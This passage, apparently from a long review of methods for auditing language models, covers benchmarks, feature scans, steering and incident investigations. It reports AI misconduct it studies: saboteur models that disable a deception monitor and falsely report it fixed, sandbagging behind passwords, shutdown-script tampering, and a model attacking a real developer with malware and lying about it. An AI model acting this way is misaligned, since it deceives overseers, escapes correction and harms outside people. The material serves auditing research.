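Sheshadri and colleagues explain that checking evidence against a known hypothesis is easy, while coming up with the right hypothesis is hard. An audit needs both useful evidence and the right conclusion from it, so the success rates of the two steps multiply. In an invented example, a tool brings out useful evidence for 80% of models, and the investigator draws the right conclusion from it 45% of the time, so the audit succeeds 36% of the time. A perfect tool would raise this to 45%, while an investigator that was right 90% of the time would raise it to 72%. Developers who tested the tool only by itself would focus on improving it, even though improving the investigator could help more.

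A stronger investigator should therefore help, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is weak by the standards of late 2026. Later work on AuditBench has mostly improved the tool instead. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the standard investigator and gave it an adapter, a small add-on to the target's parameters that makes the target describe what it has learned. The adapter was trained on hundreds of other models with known behaviours. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with it, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the paper's comparison. Scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0% in the latest version of AuditBench, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it looked.

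The adapter was better at listing behaviours than at explaining them. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a version of the model from the first auditing game rebuilt on Llama 3.3 70B. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 odd habits, up from 2 without the adapter, but never mentioned the objective behind them.

*How good are slop vestigators* describes a test of stronger investigators on a different task. Twelve AI models investigated the logs of a real incident in which a group of OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Each report's score depended mainly on how many of 38 findings from a human investigation it contained. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, at 51.5%, although it switched to an older model partway through all of its two-hour runs. More time usually raised scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 29% with ten minutes, 38.8% with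 thirty and 48.6% with two hours.

GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 38.4%. It covered 6 percentage points more of the findings when the researchers asked for a longer report, so it had uncovered some of the missing findings but left them out. This is a version of the tool-to-agent gap in a much stronger model. These scores aren't comparable with AuditBench's because the models were reconstructing a known event and had no target to question.

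### A behaviour that nobody planted

AuditBench also includes an unintended two-stage search. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviours they had not planted, and it flagged several. They then tried to reproduce each one by collecting about 17,000 new replies from the affected models. All but one appeared in less than 1% of replies and were probably due to chance.

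The exception was that some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts, and 2,235 of the 2,240 cases came from models with the stronger training against confession. That pattern pointed to the training data, which turned out to have a bug. In an average of 11% of the training pairs, the text that the model learned to prefer was a user's message.

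Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and retrained the models. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives. They repeated every experiment, which is why the current success rates differ from those first published.

### Three saboteurs and a misleading average

AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor accuses a harmless model, because all its models have a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing process on two harmless versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. They were trained on replies that another model had written under instructions to commit sabotage, with the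 instructions removed. The instructions were to do as much damage as possible for one saboteur and to be subtle for the other two, although some of the resulting examples were still blatant.

Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, with the settings Anthropic uses for real audits. It also wrote a summary report and calculated average scores for each model. A researcher who does the same job in those audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

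The averages and the automated reports exposed only the most destructive saboteur. The other two had average scores similar to those of the harmless models, and the reports on them didn't mention sabotage. The researcher found all three by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, and put the chance that each was a saboteur above 97%. In one transcript, someone asked the model to repair a crashing program that monitors other AI models for deception. The model made the detection functions return empty lists and reported that the program was fixed.

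Petri's judge almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid it. Suppose, for example, that two models each have 2,100 transcripts with an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. One model commits sabotage in 20 of its transcripts, and each of these scores 9. Its average rises by 20 × 7 / 2,100, or 0.07. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.06, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. A person who reads the 50 highest-scoring transcripts will probably see all 20.

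The harmless models made the problem worse because they behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues say that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had been as well-behaved as the released ones. A screen's quality depends on its comparison group, as it does in a GWAS.

Reading the top-ranked transcripts can mislead, since the worst transcript of a harmless model can also look bad. One harmless model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report. To see whether the behaviour recurred, the researcher looked for more clear examples of sabotage, found none, and put the chance that the model was a saboteur below 50%. One of the most useful scores for finding incriminating transcripts measured how bizarre the behaviour was, without reference to sabotage.

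The game was easy in some ways. The saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them, and Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model that recognized the audit as a test might have avoided being caught. They also think that subtle sabotage would need a different method. If a model deliberately gets a few extra answers wrong, the sabotage is detectable only in the average, not in any single transcript. For example, over 2,000 questions, a drop in accuracy from 60% to 55% is more than three standard errors, although every wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Auditors therefore need to check the averages for small, constant sabotage as well as the highest scores for rare, blatant acts.

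### Training as the confirming test

A low average score on a test may mean that a model is less able, or that it is deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging matters because developers use such tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of auditors to distinguish sandbagging from a lack of ability. An opposing team prepared five models. Two imitated the answers of a much smaller model unless a hidden "password" was present, and the other three were harmless but had features meant to arouse suspicion.

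The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then had another 80 hours, when they could also train the models. The table gives their overall estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging. The auditors probably exaggerated these estimates, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model.

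| Model | What it really was | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

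Before training, the auditors were right only about Oak. They even wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes detected deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

As an intervention experiment, the auditors trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and measured its score again. One example can't teach a model much science or programming, so a large jump suggests the model already had the ability. Cedar's score jumped, and the auditors changed their minds about it. They also lowered their estimate for Maple, but they ran out of time to train Yew, or to train any model on the hacking challenges. Their final score was two out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on those challenges would probably have exposed Oak.

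The intervention worked on every sandbagger, but it also raised the scores of some harmless models. Baobab improved on difficult science questions, and both Baobab and Yew improved at noughts and crosses. One example may show a model what kind of answer the test expects, which helps whether or not the model was holding back. An increase is therefore evidence of sandbagging only if it is larger than the increase in a comparable harmless model. The auditors had just one small model that they knew to be harmless.

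The training example also had to come from the same test. Correct answers to other tests didn't remove or reveal the sandbagging, which is a problem for tasks where auditors can't supply a correct answer themselves. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training to remove any sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

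In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small share of its trainable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. They run the same training on a control model, or on the same model with unrelated behaviours, and compare the results.

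The first test used five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their replies, each paired with a control. Ten kinds of attack designed to expose the behaviour could not distinguish these models from their controls. With limited training, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviour rather than direct examples of it.

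If the fraction of parameters is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn equally well. The best range differs between behaviours, so an auditor has to try several fractions, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. The auditor also needs to suspect a particular behaviour before making the training examples. Limited training can therefore confirm a lead, but the lead has to come from a screen. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared limited training with other methods in a realistic audit.

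### How planted behaviours differ from real ones

All these success rates are for behaviours that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than an objective that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which researchers can see by comparing the model with its earlier version. An objective that developed gradually over training might leave no such mark. The password that Taylor and colleagues used may also be easier to overcome than sandbagging that results from a model's own goals.

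Shenoy and colleagues have direct evidence that their adapter works less well when a behaviour was in the base model before the adapter's training began. They normally train the adapter on a base model, then use it on versions of that model with behaviours added later. When they added two AuditBench behaviours this way, the models described them in 22% and 26% of replies. When the behaviour was already in the base model, the rates were 8% and 10%, compared with 0% without the adapter. These lower rates are the better guide to how well the adapter would reveal an objective from ordinary training, because that objective would also be in the base model.

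Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than real ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and nobody knows whether a model with a real hidden objective would have learned anything similar. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that came to sandbag through its own reasoning might write out its plan where an auditor could read it, though it might also adapt to the auditor's methods.

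The rules of an auditing game also differ from those of a real audit. An AuditBench investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. If each successful run contains one correct guess, only about 6% of all guesses are correct even with the best tool. That is acceptable for a screen followed by confirmation, but a developer couldn't act on the unconfirmed guesses.

Tests on behaviours that nobody planted avoid some of these problems, but they need another source for the right answer. Kane and colleagues took theirs from a large automated search by other researchers, which had found prompts that make the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let training change 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for the false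 claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. The result agrees with the search, but any behaviour the search missed would count as absent, so this test can't measure misses the way a game with planted behaviours can.

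## Scans of a model's internal features, followed by steering

Most of the audits so far judged a model by its replies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this may get harder, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Auditors with access to a model's internals can scan its SAE features instead, then steer the model with the suspicious ones to see whether its behaviour changes.

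### From 2.1 million features to ten

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, meaning they gave it a short round of extra training on that narrow task. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

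To find out what had changed inside these models, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activity from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased. They then tested the top 1,000, or about 0.05%, by steering.

They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at a fixed strength and measured how often it gave misaligned replies. They adjusted the strength separately for each of the most effective features, keeping incoherent replies to at most 10%. This left ten features. Adding any of the ten to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made their replies less misaligned.

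Each of these tests covers a weakness in the other. Adding a feature might produce malicious text even if fine-tuning never makes the model use that feature. Subtracting a feature might reduce malicious text only because it disrupts whatever the model was doing. A feature that passes both tests while the model's replies still make sense is a much better candidate for the cause than a feature that passes only one.

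The features' ranks in the scan, which ordered them by how much their activity rose, show how many candidates a search like this needs to test. The strongest of the ten ranked 10th, and the others ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. None of the top nine made the final list. Testing only the top 100 would have missed six of the ten. No feature ranked between 574 and 1,000 made the final list, so a longer list of candidates would probably have added little. However many candidates are tested, this kind of scan can't find features that influence behaviour but don't become more active.

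Wang and colleagues interpreted the ten features by reading the texts that activated each one most. The strongest feature responded to quotes from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice. On this account, the model also picks up that character's other habits. Some separate evidence supports the explanation. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

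The scan can also detect a problem before it is visible in replies. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned replies appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but it was more deceptive than before on other tests.

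Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy search. They already knew about the behaviour, had prompts that brought it out and could recognize it automatically. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misalignment was probably one of the largest changes in the model. When they repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But an auditor who didn't know what behaviour to look for couldn't score the steering tests, and would have to guess from descriptions which of the 100 features mattered.

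### Two studies that reuse the design

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a similar search to prevent emergent misalignment. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a version they had trained on bad financial advice, and selected the 250 features whose activity rose most and the 250 whose activity fell most. They steered with each feature in both directions, tested a shortlist at many strengths, and kept 20.

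They then fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty whenever one of the 20 features moved further in the misaligned direction than in the original. The model could still learn the task. Without the penalty, 40% of the replies to unrelated prompts were misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the same 20 features while training on six kinds of harmful data, and the penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the task fell by about 4%.

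They measured these rates on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the features. With strong penalties, the results were better on the 44 prompts used for selection, as the winner's curse predicts. Wang and colleagues ranked and steered features with the same prompts, so their estimates for the ten features are probably somewhat too high.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also measured how much the steering stage contributes. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. Blocking the 20 features with the largest changes in activity reduced it, but by much less than blocking the 20 that passed the steering tests. Many of the largest changes therefore accompanied the misalignment without causing it.

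Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched four open models with a better comparison group. They fine-tuned one version of each model on good advice and another on harmful advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject cancelled out. Most of the 200 features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to misalignment. The researchers read descriptions of the features and picked 126 across the four models that seemed relevant, such as those for manipulation or sarcasm. Twenty-five of these induced misalignment in a well-behaved model.

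| Study | Models | Features scanned | Features steered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2.1 million | 1,000 | Kept the 10 strongest |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Llama 3.1 8B | About 131,000 | 500 | Kept the 20 strongest |
| Vetter and colleagues | Four open models | 131,000 or 262,000 per layer | 126, picked by hand | 25 induced misalignment |

Among the hand-picked features, rank in the scan did not predict how well a feature steered the model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the first study, where four of the ten strongest features came from the top 100 of 1,000. Rank may help separate promising features from unpromising ones over a wide range without predicting which of the top 200 will steer best.

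The features' descriptions were more informative than their ranks. Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 random features from the same top 200. At their best strengths, the random features made 0.06% to 0.20% of replies misaligned on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. The researchers tried extra strengths for promising features, which gave those more chances to succeed, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Picking by description requires some idea of what to look for, since someone searching for malice would not suspect a feature for a brand of dessert.

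### Why a scan score does not settle the cause

All three studies found features whose activity changed a lot but which had little effect on behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this happens. In their example, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked feature from a statistical scan to zero barely changes that probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raises it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates the problem.

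The general argument needs a little notation. Write *h* for the list of numbers that describes the model's internal activity, and *F*(*h*) for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. An intervention changes *h* to *h* + Δ. If Δ is small, the average effect on the output is approximately

α = average of Δ · ∇*F*(*h*)

The gradient ∇*F*(*h*) lists how much the output changes per unit change in each number. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

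A scan only uses the values of *h* and *F*(*h*) that occur on ordinary prompts. Let *h*₁ be one of those values of *h*, and let ζ be a direction at right angles to all the differences between them. Now imagine a second model with the output

*G*(*h*) = *F*(*h*) + ζ · (*h* − *h*₁)

On every ordinary prompt the extra term is zero, so the two models produce identical data, and any correlation or significance test gives the same result for both. But the average effect of the intervention differs between them by ζ · (average Δ). Since ζ can have any length and either sign, the same data are consistent with a large positive effect, a large negative effect or no effect. Guo and colleagues call this non-identification, and it occurs whenever the average Δ lies at least partly outside the variation in the data.

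In the simplest case, a model has two internal numbers that are always equal, so *h* = (*x*, *x*), and its output depends only on the second. Changing the first number alone would not affect the output, yet a regression of the output on that number gives a slope of 1. Only an experiment that changes one number without the other can show which one affects the output, as with two genetic variants that people always inherit together.

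The proof holds strictly only for directions in which activity never varies on ordinary prompts, and a large, varied set of prompts may leave few of these. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most 11 similar prompts. Activity across such a group can vary in at most ten directions, so almost every steering direction fell outside the space they span. Larger groups would not remove the other sources of error. If one feature usually rises with another, a regression estimate of its effect can include the other's effect. The slope across different prompts can also differ from the model's response to a small change on any one of them.

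Guo and colleagues tested four models on short tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They predicted the effect of intervening on a feature in two ways, with the gradient and with a linear probe, which is a regression of the output on the feature's activity. For features chosen by their scan, the effect estimated from the gradient was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's slope. They also ablated single features by setting their activity to zero. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

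The probe did worse than chance (50%) partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens. This was common in three of the four models. Probes that averaged over all the tokens avoided most of this problem but still exaggerated the effects.

### Attribution patching as a middle stage

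An auditor with access to the whole model can calculate the gradient directly. One backward pass, the calculation that developers use in training to work out how to adjust a model, gives the gradient for all the model's internal numbers at once. Attribution patching uses this to estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. If a feature has activity *z* and direction *d*, the predicted effect of ablating it is

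−*z* (*d* · ∇*F*)

added up over the tokens in the prompt.

Attribution patching takes far less computation than steering. Steering with 1,000 features on 44 prompts requires 44,000 replies at each strength, and steering with all 2.1 million features would require about 92 million. Attribution patching needs one backward pass per prompt, regardless of the number of features. An auditor could therefore use it to estimate the effects of all the features, including those whose activity hardly changed, and then steer with only the best candidates.

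The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, so it works best for small changes. Guo and colleagues found that it closely matched the effects of weak steering. When they steered as strongly as a feature's highest natural activity, the estimate still had the right sign almost every time. At five times that strength, it was off by more than half its own value for most features.

Attribution patching also helped to pick the right feature. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked which candidate feature had the largest effect when they steered each one at its highest natural activity. Attribution patching had ranked that feature first in 16 cases, the original scan statistic in 3 and the probe's slope in 1. They recommend using scan statistics to find candidates and basing claims about an intervention on evidence from that intervention.

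Attribution patching is harder to apply to emergent misalignment than to a question about Turkey, because it needs an output with a gradient. Guo and colleagues used the log-probability of a short, known answer, but a judge's verdict on a full reply doesn't provide a gradient in the same way. The auditor would need a substitute, such as the probability that the model repeats a misaligned reply it has already given. However, a feature might affect that reply without affecting the behaviour in general.

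### False findings and statistical controls

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for multiple testing, found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from research on the internals of AI models.

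One of its examples uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so it has learned nothing. When this network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this to some extent. Other researchers have found meaningful-looking SAE features in random networks. A correction for multiple testing removes the weakest of these findings, but not all of them. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, and a probe can pick up that information although the network does nothing useful with it.

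*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on the real model and on random versions of it, and counting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the real one. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or randomize a single part of the network, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out. For probes, comparing against random networks eliminates some false findings and substantially shrinks many others.

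Some of these checks take only one extra run of the model. With *B* random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (*B* + 1), so 20 versions are enough to test one finding at the 0.05 level. If an auditor tests 1,000 features and applies the Bonferroni correction, the required level is 0.00005, which takes about 20,000 versions. The checks are therefore better suited to a short list of features than to a broad screen.

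Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to control false findings in the screen itself. Enkhbayar searched Pythia-70M, a very small language model, for features related to whether a film review was positive. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but was made without using the reviews' labels. A regression then used all the features and their knockoffs to predict the label. Each feature's score, *W*, is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.

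A feature with no real link to the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the method chooses the lowest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested 512 features and selected 129 at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

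The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs imitate the features accurately. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although SAE features are never negative and many are zero most of the time. One selected feature was active on only 5% of the inputs. If a useless feature is visibly different from its artificial copy, it may no longer be equally likely to score above or below that copy. The guarantee also applies to the average over many repetitions, so it doesn't ensure that at most 10% of these 129 features are false.

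Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features. This selection could easily exclude an audit's target, because a feature for a rarely triggered behaviour would be inactive on most text. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three-quarters of the tested features carry no relevant signal, but some may have a real link that was too weak to detect. The method also treats two features that always occur together as unrelated to the label, because neither adds information beyond the other.

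Even with perfect knockoffs, the selected features would only be associated with the reviews' labels. The method doesn't test whether the model uses those features. Knockoffs can make a list of candidates more reliable, but Guo and colleagues' argument applies to that list as much as to any other.

### The limits of steering

Steering changes the model directly, so it tests whether a feature causes a behaviour rather than only correlating with it. If adding the feature produces the behaviour, the feature is sufficient to produce it, but the model may normally produce it another way. When Vetter and colleagues added one feature to Gemma 3 27B, 62% of its replies were misaligned. Fine-tuning the same model on harmful advice never raised the rate above 35%, so steering did not just reproduce the effect of fine-tuning.

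Subtracting the feature from a model that already misbehaves is a better test of whether the model uses it than adding the feature to induce misbehavior, and the two tests can give different results. Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the features that induced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress misalignment in the misaligned versions of those models.

Reducing misalignment by steering a feature doesn't prove that a change in that feature caused the misalignment. Adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty to one misaligned version of Gemma 2 cut its misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. Fine-tuning had made this feature less active, which may have contributed to the misalignment. But adding the feature could also have lowered the rate by counteracting a different cause.

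Vetter and colleagues also tried to activate features more naturally, by training the models on the documents that activated each feature most, out of a million from the web. This raised the activity of 21 of the 23 features they tested. But it did not reliably produce coherent misalignment for any of the three features they examined further, even when a language model first turned the documents into tidy answers to questions. The highest rate was 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the replies were incoherent.

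This doesn't rule out a role for the features, because models trained on raw web pages often began to write like web pages, which makes the comparison poor. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for the same model when the documents were random. The content and form of the training data both evidently matter, and a rise in a feature's activity doesn't guarantee the behaviour that steering produces.

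Another difficulty is the strength of the interventions. In the first round of steering, Ustaomeroglu and Qu added a vector to every token, whereas on ordinary text a feature is active on only some tokens. The added vector was 0.7 times as long as the typical activation vector at that layer. If the two vectors are roughly at right angles, adding them turns the model's activation by about 35 degrees. A limit on incoherent replies removes the worst distortions, but a model can still write fluent text in a state it would never reach without steering.

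Steering with random features at similar strengths for comparison, as Vetter and colleagues did, helps rule out that any strong steering produces misalignment. Auditors can also limit steering to activation strengths that occur naturally. For suppressing a feature, ablation is more realistic than subtracting a fixed amount at every token, because it removes only the activity that is present. Subtraction can push a feature below zero, a value it never has in ordinary use.

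### Causes that hide behind a backup

A negative result is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that ablations sometimes change nothing because other parts of the network make up for the loss, which is called the hydra effect. An auditor who tests features one at a time can therefore wrongly rule out a real cause. Attribution patching can miss such features too, since it also estimates the effect of one change at a time.

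For example, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty worked well when the model went through the training data once. When they continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered whether the 20 features had changed meaning, later layers had learned to work around the penalty, or other activity in the same or earlier layers had taken over.

To test the role of the later layers, the researchers froze them, and misalignment still returned. The SAE still described its layer's activity accurately, which suggests that the features had kept their meaning. When the researchers replaced that layer's activity with the original model's while the model wrote its reply, the misalignment disappeared, so the cause had to be in that layer or an earlier one. They then repeated the search on the new model and found other features that could steer it. When they blocked both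 sets of features from the start, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training.

Blocking the first 20 features reduced misalignment, so they were a real cause, but they were not the only possible one. An auditor who removes a cause should therefore scan again, as the researchers did here. Testing features in groups also helps, but a shortlist of 80 features contains 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three.

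### Comparing weights and outputs

The scans in these studies are a kind of model diffing, which compares a model with an earlier version of itself to see what training changed. Model diffing doesn't require an SAE. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its method splits the difference between the two sets of weights into simple patterns and keeps only the largest one in each part of the model, on the theory that a planted behaviour is concentrated in that pattern.

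On AuditBench, scanning a model's internal features and then steering worked substantially better than earlier methods for models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but hardly better than the baseline for models that had learned it from example conversations. Text completion had the same weakness in AuditBench's own tests, so the method's success may depend on how researchers planted the behaviour.

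The same paper also tests a method that compares outputs. As the model generates text, the method amplifies the difference between the model's next-word predictions and those of a reference model. This brings out words that fine-tuning has made more likely but that would still almost never appear in an ordinary reply. The method performed about as well as comparing weights. Auditors who don't have the earlier version can still use it, with a model given safety instructions as the reference.

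*Diff Mining* (2026) takes a similar approach but compares the two models' preferences on a fixed collection of texts and doesn't use the differences to steer what the model writes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model looked for hidden rules in a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. It found most of the rules called redirects but missed most rules of other types.

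All these methods are screens that can suggest what training changed, but an auditor still has to show that the change affects behaviour. The same is true of tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, which Anthropic now uses in some of its monitoring. Lindsey considers this work promising but writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. Like a feature's label, a description such as "the model is planning to hide an error" is a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it, though it is easy to mistake for a confirmed finding because it is so readable.

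## Intervention experiments on misbehaviour in real models

When a model misbehaves and nobody planted the behaviour, investigators have a transcript but no known cause to check their explanations against. The transcript may include the model's written reasoning, which can be wrong about why the model acted. To test an explanation, investigators go back to a point just before the misbehaviour, change one thing in the model's context, and let the model continue from there many times. They do the same without the change and compare how often the model misbehaves. Another language model simulates the outside world, so the reruns harm nobody.

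Many reruns are necessary because a single transcript can be a fluke. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, a model broke into a company's systems, recognized the company's name and stopped. When Anthropic reran the incident from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### Shutdown and ambiguous instructions

A dispute from 2025 is a simple example of the method. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models rewrote the shutdown script so they could carry on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow the shutdown, and much more often without that instruction. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

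In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When they reran the test with an added statement that the shutdown took priority, even if problems remained unsolved, the models they tested stopped interfering.

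Palisade replied with *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more models and prompt variants. Clearer instructions often reduced sabotage, but some models still sabotaged the shutdown when the prompt explicitly told them not to. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the original result for o3, but not every model's behaviour. The rerun doesn't completely rule out self-preservation, since a model that preferred to keep running but obeyed clear orders would have produced the same result.

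### An attack on a software developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models can hack using "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems (UK AISI, *Incident Report*). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst thing the team found, an attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on the maintainer of a real software project.

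XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project whose developer was not involved in the test. It made an account, submitted a code change containing malware, and emailed the developer to urge approval. When another programmer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the malware an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to put it back. The developer never accepted the change.

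Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Some of the challenges were faulty because solving them required a network that the instructions put off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the developer a "persona", meaning a character in the simulation. This suggested the innocent explanation that the model attacked because it thought no real person was there. In August, AISI was not yet sure what the model had understood, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

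### Sixteen clarifications

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the innocent explanation. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers made such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. In it, they replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications.

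One clarification was that the developer's account was older than the exercise, and another was that the model had found the account only through a keyword match. Others were that the developer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. Another was that the attack could not reach the flag, because nothing in the target network used the developer's software.

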